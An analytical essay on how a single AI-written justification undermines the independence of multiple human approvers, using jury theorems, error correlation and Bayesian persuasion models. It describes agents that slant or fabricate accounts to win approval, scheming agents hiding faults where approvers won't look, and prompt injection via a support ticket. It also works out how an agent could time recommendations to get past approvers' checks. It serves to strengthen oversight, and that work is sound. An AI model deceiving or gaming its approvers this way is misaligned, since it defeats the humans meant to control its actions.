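# Persuasive AI-written justifications and the independence of human approvals

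## What several approvals are for, and what the approvers read

Multi-person approval is a rule that an action may go ahead only after two or more people have each consented to it. Banks apply it to large transfers, hospitals to certain dangerous drugs, and software companies to changes in the systems their customers rely on. Its other names include dual control, the two-person rule and the four-eyes principle. The rule is based on the assumption that when one approver makes a mistake, another has a fair chance of catching it.

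AI agents make it harder to assume that approvers judge independently. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask a person for permission. The agent may also write the justification for its request, and when several people must approve, they may all read the same justification. If it misleads one of them, it may well mislead the others in the same way.

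### Three reasons to ask more than one person

The most familiar reason to require several approvals is to catch honest mistakes. A competent person misreads a line or forgets an exception, and a colleague who looks at the same request notices. A single mistake can be expensive. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside assessment of a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published, cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which deployed erroneous code on 1 August 2012. Within 45 minutes the code had sent more than four million orders into the market, and the losses came to more than $460 million. One bad change to a powerful system had passed ordinary controls without any deception.

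Institutions also want protection from an approver who is dishonest or acting under threat. If a transfer needs two officers, a thief with one accomplice in the finance department cannot move the money without also bribing or coercing the other officer. Several signatures also mark a decision as the organisation's own and keep any one employee from carrying all the blame.

Protection against both error and corruption depends on the approvers' independence. A proposed action is a *faulty request* if a fully informed approver would refuse it. An approver's *miss rate* is the share of faulty requests that the approver approves, and the *joint miss rate* is the share that get every approval they need. Approvers have *independence* when one approver's miss on a faulty request does not make another's more likely. This has little to do with whether the approvers know each other, since two strangers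 lack independence if both believe the same false statement. Similarly, a second approver adds little protection against corruption if the same bribe or threat reaches both.

Requiring several approvals spreads responsibility even when the approvers don't judge independently. If two approvers copy the third, all three have still signed the decision. An organisation can run such a process for years, with complete paperwork, and gain nothing except more people to hold responsible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of the related danger that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, because it gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it.

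Gaube and colleagues favour dividing oversight among several people with different tasks. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer follows what operators and developers tell each other. Three approvers who all read the same page are instead repeating one another's work, which helps only to the extent that they would make different mistakes.

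### A legal example: Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* bars the deployer (the organisation using the system) from acting or making a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

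In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the so-called Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this wording but moved the date from which the rule applies to 2 December 2027, so it does not yet bind anyone. The rule will apply to a system already in use before then only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

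The rule is meant to guard against error. Recital 73, part of the explanatory preamble to the European Union's Act, refers to the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for a person. The recital also shows that the requirement is modest, since the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically.

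So the Act requires each person to verify the match separately, but neither the article nor the recital mentions separate evidence. If two officers each pressed "confirm" beneath the same pair of photographs and the same similarity score, the log would show the same two entries even if the second officer had trusted the score and barely glanced at the face. Another paragraph of Article 14 addresses this temptation in general terms, by requiring providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

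The two-person rule in Article 14(5) is also narrow, since it covers only remote biometric identification. The European Commission says that unlocking a smartphone and logging in to an online bank account fall outside that category. An AI agent's request to change permissions on a payment system is even further from it, so an organisation that wants several people to approve such a change cannot take the design from this rule.

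### The path of a request

Suppose that a company has an AI agent doing routine work on its computer systems, and the agent asks to change who can access a payment system. It wants to add one account to the group that can release payments. Three people must all agree: an engineer, a finance manager and a security officer. Each of them is an *approver*, a person whose consent the action needs before it goes ahead. Each receives the same one-page justification with a link to the logs. The request travels like this:

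1. The company's systems produce the *primary record*, the material that the request is about: access logs, the list of current permissions, the support ticket that set the agent to work.
2. The agent reads some of the record and writes the *justification*, a summary and rationale arguing for the change. Like any summary, it leaves out nearly everything.
3. The approval screen shows each approver the page, the link, and a choice between yes and no.
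4. The approvers vote.
5. If all three have voted yes, software carries out the change.

The approvers' views become dependent on one another at the second step, before any of them has seen anything. Suppose the agent writes that the account belongs to a nightly program that matches payments to invoices, and that the program has been failing since Tuesday because it lacks a permission. According to the logs, the account actually belonged to a contractor who left in the spring. The engineer considers whether a matching program would need this permission, the finance manager whether the matching can wait, and the security officer whether a smaller permission would do. These are sensible questions that draw on different expertise, and all three people may answer them correctly, but every question assumes that the program owns the account.

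The link to the logs is the only thing on the approval screen that could make the three approvers' views independent again. But checking the logs takes much longer than reading the justification, and an approver who opens them has already read it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research and has no new experiment, lists anchoring among the biases that hamper oversight: people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the example, the security officer might open the logs, search for Tuesday, find a real failure of the matching program and close the window satisfied. An approver who starts from the justification mostly checks what it mentions, and it doesn't mention the contractor.

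The logs may also be less independent of the agent than they look. If the agent wrote some of the entries, approvers who follow the link are reading a longer version of the agent's own account.

The command that the software executes may also differ from the English paragraph that the approvers consented to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. If the command adds the account to a larger group than the page describes, all three approvers have agreed to a change that none of them saw.

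*Lessons from External Review* starts from the concern that when developers write their own safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect the argument. An agent arguing for its own request is in much the same position. The six members of the review team first read DeepMind's paper independently and noted their concerns, which kept them from copying one another. Reading independently could not supply what the paper left out, so the team recommends that reviewers obtain the underlying material, such as a model of the system and the developer's analysis of hazards. Approvers who independently read the same justification face the same limitation, and in the worst case three of them miss as many faulty requests as one would alone.

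### Where a misleading justification comes from

A false or slanted sentence in the justification can have four origins. They are worth treating separately, mainly because the primary record is a good defence against only some of them.

The simplest case is honest error. Language models hallucinate, producing false content that reads like fact. Mitchell and colleagues describe a variant specific to agents, in which the agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong parameters, or misreports what the tool returned. The agent in the example may have confused two accounts whose names differ by one letter. Such a mistake isn't meant to mislead anyone, and an approver who compares the page with the list of accounts has a good chance of finding it.

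A justification can also mislead because training rewarded approval. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an alert overseer may hold back approval where a tired one accepts any fluent rationale. If developers then count approvals as successes, the system can drift towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even though no developer intended this. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. In the example, the agent would open with the failing program and leave out who used the account last, because approvers have tended to approve pages written that way. Every sentence on the page might be true, and an approver could discover the omission only by checking the logs, which the page gave no reason to do.

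The AI may instead be covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend, which researchers call *scheming*. Such an agent would want the account open for some later use and would write whatever got it opened. How much skill this takes is in dispute. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, DeepMind argued that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and aware of its own situation, to cause severe harm this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses Knight Capital as a counterexample on stealth, since a single accepted change was enough to cause the damage. The objection is especially strong for approval processes, where people accept changes one at a time. But Knight Capital was an accident, so it is good evidence of what one accepted change can do but much weaker evidence of how easily an AI could get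 a harmful change accepted on purpose.

In practice, an aim of this kind is hard to distinguish from the effects of training. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. An agent may do that only because it has learned which failures users notice. Whatever the cause, an agent that can predict what an approver won't read can put the problem there.

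Finally, an outsider may have influenced the AI's input. Agents read tickets, emails, web pages and files, all of which other people can write in. Gaube and colleagues count spotting malicious manipulation among the tasks of human oversight, and a shared justification makes that task harder. For example, an attacker might file a support ticket stating that the account belongs to the matching program. The agent restates the claim in its own words, and the approvers read it as a fact from the company's own tool, with no sign that an outsider supplied it. An approver who opens the primary record finds the ticket, which matches the justification. A source the attacker could not write to would help, such as the personnel file that shows when the contractor left.

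### The load on approvers

All of this assumes that approvers have time to look, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt. People who work with agents approve one prompt after another so that the agent can continue, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. This is partly because there is so much material. To follow an agent properly, an overseer would have to take in its reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them, and its exchanges with other components. This material is dense and arrives quickly, and parts of it can change or disappear before anyone reads them. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

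The approver also has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and remember what the agent has done so far. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current interfaces are not built to support this work, and oversight rules specify what overseers must be able to do but hardly consider whether they can do it at every decision. The evidence for agents is still early and relies heavily on users' own accounts. Firmer evidence from older research on automation similarly shows that people are poor at staying vigilant over a system that rarely needs their intervention.

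In a process with three approvers, fatigue raises each person's miss rate and also makes their judgments less independent. A rested engineer might open the logs out of curiosity, and a rested finance manager might telephone the team that runs the matching program, so their views of the request would rest on different information. When all three are working through a long queue, the quickest way to deal with each item is to read the page and vote, which leaves them all relying on the same text.

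Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies, including an additional review by another person for consequential actions. Whether this helps depends on what that person reads. A reviewer who has the same queue and reads the same page as the first will often add a signature but no independent check. Mitchell and colleagues also propose role separation, meaning that nobody should give an approval they benefit from. This is a sound defence against corrupt approvers, but it doesn't stop honest ones from being misled by false claims on the page.

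## Calculating what several approvals are worth

Suppose three approvers each miss 20% of faulty requests. The share that all three miss could be anything from zero, if there is no request that all of them miss, to 20%, if they always miss the same ones. You can therefore tell little about the value of having three approvers from how good each one is, because that value depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Most of the mathematics on this subject builds on an eighteenth-century theorem about juries.

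### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a group of three is right 89.6% of the time, a group of five 94.2% and a group of eleven 98.8%.

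The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this by comparing the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. After enough tosses, close to 80% of the results are correct, which is a comfortable majority.

All three approvers of the payment-system request must agree, which is stricter than majority rule. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss a problem is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With five approvers, it would be 0.03%.

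By these figures, a couple of extra signatures are well worth collecting, but the figures hold only if the approvals are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tempting mistake to conclude that votes are statistically independent because a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another. Anything that influences several voters at once will still correlate their votes. The entry's examples are shared evidence such as witness reports, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat.

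### When every juror has the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) works out what happens to Condorcet's theorem when the shared influence is the evidence itself. The paper contrasts two situations. In one, each juror views the crime scene from a different angle, so every extra juror brings new evidence. In the other, all the jurors review the same body of evidence, which doesn't grow as jurors are added. Dietrich and List argue that most real juries, and many committees and expert panels, are in the second situation.

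To see why this breaks Condorcet's condition, imagine an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". If the votes were independent given the defendant's guilt, those ten votes would not help predict the eleventh. But the observer will reasonably infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Since each juror reads the evidence alone and makes separate mistakes, the votes may well be independent *given the evidence*, but they are not independent *given the truth*, which is what an approval process needs.

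Dietrich and List measure a juror's competence by the chance of matching the ideal reading of the evidence, which is the verdict the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. They assume that this chance is better than even for each juror. Evidence is misleading when even the ideal reading is wrong, for instance when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Their main result is that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. This limit is typically below certainty, however many jurors are added.

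The proof has two steps:

1. Take one particular body of evidence. Given that evidence, the votes are independent and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading. Condorcet's own argument then applies, with the ideal reading in place of the truth, so a large jury's majority almost certainly matches the ideal reading.
2. The ideal reading is correct exactly when the evidence is not misleading. Averaging over all the bodies of evidence that might have turned up, the majority is correct as often as the evidence points the right way.

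Voting therefore cancels out jurors' individual misreadings of the evidence but does not correct faults in the evidence itself. The result also holds when jurors take in only part of the evidence.

If the approvers of the payment-system request read only the agent's page, that page is their whole body of evidence. An ideal reader of the page would approve, even one who knows that some justifications mislead, because this one looks just like the pages that accompany sound requests. The votes of a thousand approvers would establish, with great confidence, only that the page supports approval.

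Dietrich and List also ask how sure one can be of guilt after a unanimous guilty verdict, if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. If jurors are right 80% of the time and satisfy Condorcet's condition, twelve votes for "guilty" raise the odds of guilt to nearly 17 million to one. But if the jurors share evidence that misleads in one case in ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote cannot rise above 90%, whatever the size of the jury. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95% could then never convict on such a vote, even, as they put it, with ten million jurors.

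### Three approvers and one justification

The same reasoning gives numbers for an approval process in which each approver's miss rate stays at 20% but the misses cluster. In this example, the justification misleads approvers in 10% of faulty requests, and each approver misses 90% of those and 12.2% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122, which is still 20%, so an auditor who checked the approvers one at a time would notice no difference.

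Assume that approvers err independently within each of the two groups of requests, as jurors do in the model once the evidence is given. Then the joint miss rate for three approvers is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.122³ = 0.0729 + 0.0016 ≈ 7.5%.

This is about nine times the 0.8% that independence would give. If 500 requests in a batch of 10,000 are faulty, 37 of them get through, whereas independent approvers would let through 4. About 98% of the joint misses come from requests with misleading justifications, which make up only a tenth of the faulty requests.

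The last approvals add the least protection, even though they look like the final safeguard. The first approver misses 20% of faulty requests. The second misses 47% of those the first missed, and the third misses 79% of those the first two missed. A fourth would miss 88% of those that got past the first three. The miss rate rises because each earlier miss makes it more likely that the justification is misleading.

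Going from three approvers to five lowers the joint miss rate only to 5.9%. It would take 24 approvers to reach the 0.8% that three independent ones would have achieved. Halving the share of misleading justifications, from 10% to 5%, would bring three approvers down to 3.8%, which is a larger gain than two more signatures provide. (The calculation treats that share as fixed, though an agent that chose its wording to win approval could push it up.)

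Even the slow gain from adding approvers may be partly an illusion. The joint miss rate keeps falling because each approver has a 10% chance of refusing when the justification misleads. Those refusals are useful if they come from approvers who noticed something odd. In Dietrich and List's model, however, they would be misreadings of a page that supports approval, and approvers who misread at that rate would refuse sound requests just as often. An extra signature would then block good and bad requests in nearly the same proportion, so those approved would be hardly any safer. This is easier to see under majority rule, where the other approvers outvote a stray refusal. In the same example, a majority of three wrongly approves 13.4% of faulty requests and a majority of five 11.3%. As more approvers are added, the figure approaches 10%, the share of faulty requests with misleading justifications.

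### What changes if approvers hold evidence of their own

Condorcet's optimistic conclusion could hold again if every approver had a separate item of evidence, but the conditions are demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Something in the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable, in which case the doctors' evidence would be separate but not independent. Three approvers who consult three different logs have the same problem if the agent wrote to all of them.

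Most approvers rely partly on the justification and partly on what they know or look up. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies an older model that fits this situation. Each voter copies the verdict of a common source with some probability, and otherwise judges independently. The common source is traditionally an "opinion leader", but it could also be a justification.

In this model, if the probability of copying is below d/(1 + d), the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added, even if the source they copy is always wrong. Here d is the probability that a voter's own judgment is right minus the probability that it is wrong. For approvers whose own judgment is right 80% of the time, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the threshold is 37.5%. An approver who copies at that rate uses their own judgment the other 62.5% of the time, so when the source is wrong they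 are right with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If approvers copy more often than that, a large group will almost always be wrong when the source is wrong.

A rule that requires every approver's consent has no such sharp threshold, but giving each approver separate evidence can still make a big difference. In the earlier example, if that evidence lowers each approver's miss rate on requests with misleading justifications from 90% to 50%, and the remaining misses are independent, the joint miss rate for three approvers falls from 7.5% to 1.4%. Each individual's overall miss rate falls only from 20% to 16%, so an organisation that judged the evidence by its effect on individual accuracy would greatly underrate it.

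### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

The *error correlation* is a common measure of how often two approvers make the same mistakes. It is 0 when they miss faulty requests independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. In the example, both approvers miss a faulty request with probability 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.122², or 9.4%. If they missed requests independently, both would miss 4%, so the excess is 5.4 percentage points. If they always missed the same requests, both would miss 20%, an excess of 16 points. The error correlation is the actual excess divided by the largest possible excess, which is 5.4/16, or about 0.34.

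From this comes the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes in hand. For n votes with an average correlation r it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three approvers with a correlation of r = 0.34 provide 3/(1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 1.8 effective votes. Five provide about 2.1. The number of effective votes never exceeds 1/r, about 2.9 here, however many approvers sign.

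The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys. A pollster who interviews ten neighbours learns less than one who interviews ten strangers, because neighbours resemble one another. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance, the usual measure of random scatter, by n. When the answers have a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent answers that would be equally precise. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much noise averaging removes.

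Researchers have recently applied this calculation to panels of AI models that grade other models' output. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error when it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore worth 2.2 effective votes, and a larger panel with the same correlation could not have passed 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, only 0.2 percentage points more than the best single model.

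Treating correlated votes as independent also makes evidence look more certain than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges amount to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. The study ran a statistical test on repeated samples of 100 comparisons, each with 1,000 votes from the ten judges. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when the test counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when it counted each comparison once.

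### Why the effective number does not give the rate of unanimous error

The joint miss rate can't be calculated from the individual miss rate and the number of effective votes alone. In the example, the joint miss rate is 7.5%, but raising the individual miss rate of 0.2 to the power of 1.8, the number of effective votes, gives 5.7%. The estimate is wrong because the error correlation only describes pairs of approvers. How often three or five approvers miss together depends on how their misses cluster in larger groups, which can differ greatly for the same pairwise correlation.

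Karge's copying model provides a clean comparison. When the common source is exactly as accurate as the voters, Karge shows that the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying. Let approvers and source each be wrong on 20% of faulty requests, and let approvers copy the source 58% of the time. The individual miss rate is then 20% and the error correlation 0.34, just as in the example with misleading justifications. An auditor who compared approvers in pairs could not tell the two processes apart. Their joint miss rates are nevertheless different, and the ratio between them grows with every added approver:

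| Approvers | If independent | Misleading justification in 10% of faulty requests | Copying a common source 58% of the time | 0.2 to the power of the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.5% | 0.35% | 1.9% |

The difference comes from how often the common cause occurs and how many approvers it misleads. The misleading justification affects only a tenth of faulty requests but misleads nine in ten approvers. The common source errs twice as often but misleads only two in three, so a long run of approvers is more likely to include someone it doesn't mislead. The misleading justification is therefore more dangerous when every approver must agree.

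Kohli's panel shows that the shortcut can err in the other direction too. The nine models had an average error rate of about 32%. Raising that to the power of the effective number, 2.2, gives a prediction that all nine would be wrong on 86 of the 1,000 items, but Kohli counted 51. Assuming independence would give a prediction of fewer than one, so using the effective number is much more accurate, though still well off.

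Correlation can improve a majority's accuracy while making unanimous error far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a panel of three advisers in which all three are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.52. The majority is right on 80% of questions, slightly more than the 78.4% that three independent advisers would achieve. But all three are wrong on 20% of questions, against 2.7% under independence. Evaluating this panel by its majority vote would therefore miss a serious problem with using it to approve actions unanimously.

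In the same paper, Sasahara and colleagues simulated how correlation raises the rate of unanimous error in larger panels. They gave each of 14 simulated advisers a score that combined a random number shared by the whole panel with one of the adviser's own. An adviser was right if the score fell below a cut-off, set so that each was right 70% of the time. They varied how strongly the scores correlated by changing the weight of the shared number, and simulated 400,000 questions at each setting.

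If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In the simulations, this happened about once in 2,000 questions when the correlation between their scores was 0.2, and about once in 66 when it was 0.5. The corresponding correlations between errors, which is the measure used for the approvers, are lower, at roughly 0.12 and 0.32. The stronger setting is therefore close to the approvers' 0.34, and even the weaker one makes unanimous error about ten thousand times more common than it would be with independent advisers. The simulations are purely synthetic, and generating the correlation differently would give different figures.

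The 14 advisers also show how much an "effective" size depends on what it is supposed to match. In the stronger setting, the panel is worth about 2.7 independent advisers by Kish's formula, and 3.5 if the aim is to match its rate of unanimous error. Sasahara and colleagues prefer to match how often the panel visibly splits, with at least two advisers on each side, which gives 6.6.

An approver or manager cannot see any of this from the votes, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right on 99.99%.

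### Hard requests

Approvers who read different text can still miss the same requests, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose the fault in a permission change is visible only to somebody who traces a chain of nested user groups. Three approvers might each read a separate account of the change, written independently by a different analyst, and all fail to trace the chain. If a tenth of faulty requests are like this and each approver misses 90% of them, the joint miss rate is again 7.5% and the error correlation 0.34, even though the approvers share no justification.

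Less extreme difficulty can also matter. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions that advisers answer correctly 70% of the time on average. In one set, every adviser has a 70% chance of being right on every question. In the other, half the questions are hard, with a 51% chance, and half are easy, with an 89% chance. In both sets, the advisers answer each question independently of one another. A group of 14 advisers reaches a correct majority on 93.8% of the uniform questions but only 76.5% of the mixed ones. All 14 are wrong on about one in 43,000 mixed questions, compared with one in 20 million uniform ones.

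If a request is hard enough that most approvers get it wrong, adding approvers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Three approvers who each wrongly approve 60% of such requests will approve 65% of them by majority, and the share rises towards 100% as more approvers join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the jury theorem that allows for such requests. If circumstances favour the right answer more often than the wrong one, larger groups still do better overall. As groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which circumstances favour neither answer.

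The two causes call for different remedies. Separate evidence may defeat a misleading justification, but a request that is hard whichever evidence the approver sees needs a more skilled approver or more time. Kohli tried to measure how much of the AI judges' shared error came from difficulty, taking disagreement among the 100 human annotators as a sign that an item was hard. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which should leave only the correlation that difficulty produces, cut the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty also explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% when items were graded more finely by difficulty.

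Most of that correlation therefore seems to have come from something other than difficulty, at least as people experience it. The items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for a language model, so difficulty could explain more of the correlation than this suggests. But the models also showed a clear sign of shared bias. When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers labeled the two sentences contradictory where most people saw no contradiction.

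## When the justification is chosen to win approval

The calculations so far have treated the share of misleading justifications as fixed, which is reasonable if the errors are accidental. But if the author wants approval, or if training has rewarded the author for getting it, the share depends on what approvers will accept. Economists have modeled the extreme case, in which the author picks the most effective reporting rule available and the readers know the rule.

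### Persuading one careful reader

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether an interested party can sway a rational reader who knows about that interest. In their example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) but must report the result honestly. A fully revealing investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. To maximize convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

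The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose that 60% of an agent's requests are sound and the rest are faulty, and that an approver consents only when at least 90% sure that a request is sound. Without further information the approver refuses everything. If the agent recommended exactly the sound requests, 60% would go through. It can do better:

1. Out of 100 requests, the agent recommends all 60 sound ones.
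2. The approver will follow the recommendations as long as 90% of them are sound, so the agent can make up to 60/0.9, or 66.7, recommendations.
3. That leaves room for 6.7 faulty requests, which is one in six of the 40.

The agent wins approval for 66.7% of its requests, and the approver's miss rate is 16.7%.

The trick works because the approver would have refused by default, so the agent loses nothing by admitting that a request is faulty. It can be candid about five out of six faulty requests, and that candour makes its recommendation of the sixth believable. The approver can be certain that a request is faulty if the agent doesn't recommend it, and is exactly 90% sure that a recommended request is sound, which is just enough to approve it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge in this position would gain from even a small amount of additional evidence.

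Their general result explains why 66.7% is the maximum. Rational updating requires only that the approver's confidence after reading average out to the confidence held before. Here the approver ends up at 0% a third of the time and at 90% two thirds of the time, which averages to the starting confidence of 60%. The agent's chance of approval is 0 when the approver's confidence is below 90% and 1 otherwise, so its graph is a step. The agent's highest achievable chance of approval at any starting confidence is the height of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above that step. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 0% confidence to 1 at 90%, so its height at 60% is 0.6/0.9, or 66.7%.

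### Three readers of the same message

Three approvers who share the 90% standard and read the same recommendation will hold the same belief and vote the same way. Each misses the same 16.7% of faulty requests, so the second and third approvals catch none that the first missed.

Suppose each approver also has a check that flags half of all faulty requests and never flags a sound one, and that the checks fail independently. If the agent keeps its old rule, a faulty request gets through only if it gets a recommendation and passes all three checks. The joint miss rate falls to 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 2.1%.

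However, the agent may not keep to its old rule. A clean check is evidence that a request is sound, so an approver whose check is clean can accept a weaker recommendation and still be 90% sure. If approvers reason this way about their own checks, the agent can recommend a third of the faulty requests. Approvers may also reason that their consent matters only if both colleagues consent, which would mean that the colleagues' checks were clean too. The agent could then recommend every request. Of the 40 faulty requests in 100, 5 would pass all three checks, so 60 of the 65 requests that passed would be sound, which is still more than 90%.

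| Situation | Faulty requests recommended | Faulty requests approved by all three |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Checks, agent keeps its rule | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| Checks, agent adapts, approvers count on their own check | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| Checks, agent adapts, approvers also count on colleagues' checks | 100% | 12.5% |

With only two approvers who rely on each other's checks, the agent could cancel the whole benefit. It would recommend two thirds of faulty requests, and a quarter of those would pass both checks, so the joint miss rate would return to 16.7%.

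Even if approvers did not relax, an agent that could predict the checks could evade them by recommending only the faulty requests that all three would miss. The joint miss rate would again be 12.5%, and the checks would never flag a recommended request, so the agent's recommendations might look excellent. Separate checks therefore protect best when the agent cannot predict them and approvers demand as much of the justification as they would without the checks.

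### A known rule and a rational reader

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the reader knows the sender's rule, and the sender cannot distort or hide the rule's result. They consider this a fair approximation when the law requires disclosure, or when researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. People who approve an AI agent's requests are in a weaker position, since they can at best estimate its rule from how earlier recommendations turned out. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who cannot commit to a rule never gains more from rational readers than one who can, so 66.7% is still the upper limit.

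*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an intermediate case, in which a report sometimes follows the official rule and sometimes contains whatever the sender likes, and the reader cannot tell which. If the agent in the approval example abandons its rule and recommends whatever it has up to one time in six, it loses nothing, because it can compensate by being stricter the rest of the time. If it does so more often, fewer than 90% of its recommendations are sound, and a rational approver should refuse them all.

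The assumption that approvers are rational matters more. An approver who believed every recommendation would approve all 100 requests, including the 40 faulty ones. On average, a rational approver does at least as well by reading the message as by ignoring it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms its readers, limited rationality may be the reason. The 66.7% ceiling is therefore not guaranteed to hold for tired people with a long queue.

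### A sender who needs every vote

In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) extend the theory to a group whose members tolerate different amounts of doubt and may care about different aspects of a project. The sender needs every vote and is the voters' only source of information.

If a project is either good for all the voters or bad for all of them, only the strictest voter constrains the sender. Evidence strong enough to convince this voter also convinces the rest, so the sender does as well as if the strictest voter decided alone. Suppose the engineer in the approval example needs 80% confidence, the finance manager 90% and the security officer 95%. The agent can recommend up to 7.9% of faulty requests, the most that the security officer's standard allows, and the other two signatures make no difference. If the strictest approver needs 90% confidence, raising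 that standard to 95% more than halves the joint miss rate, while adding more approvers at 90% leaves it unchanged.

Bardhi and Guo also prove that adding a voter never helps the sender, though it doesn't always hinder the sender.

Under a unanimity rule, the sender's messages have the same effect whether they are public or private. A voter's consent matters only if everyone else consents, so each voter reasons as though all the others had received a favourable message. The same holds if the voters decide one after another, in any order. Sending three approvers separate, private justifications therefore gives no protection in this model if the same author controls the content of all three.

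If a project needs fewer than all the votes, however, a sender who can write to voters privately and base each message on all the facts can get practically every project approved, good or bad. In Bardhi and Guo's example, either of two voters can approve a project alone. The sender nearly always recommends approval to both. It rarely recommends approval to just one, but does so much more often when the project is good for both. A voter who is told to approve reasons that their vote is decisive only if the other voter was told to reject, which mostly happens with good projects. So the voter approves, and nearly all the bad projects pass as well.

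Bardhi and Guo see this as a reason to require unanimity when a sender communicates in private. Real approvers may not think so carefully about when their vote is decisive, but approvers who simply trusted the messages they received would be no harder to persuade.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about committees, finding that private messages leave the sender no better off than public ones and possibly worse off. The results probably differ because the two-voter scheme depends on coordinating the messages. Bardhi and Guo find that when a project is good for all voters or bad for all, a sender who must draw each voter's message independently can no longer be certain of approval. The danger in private messages therefore comes from a single author who can coordinate them.

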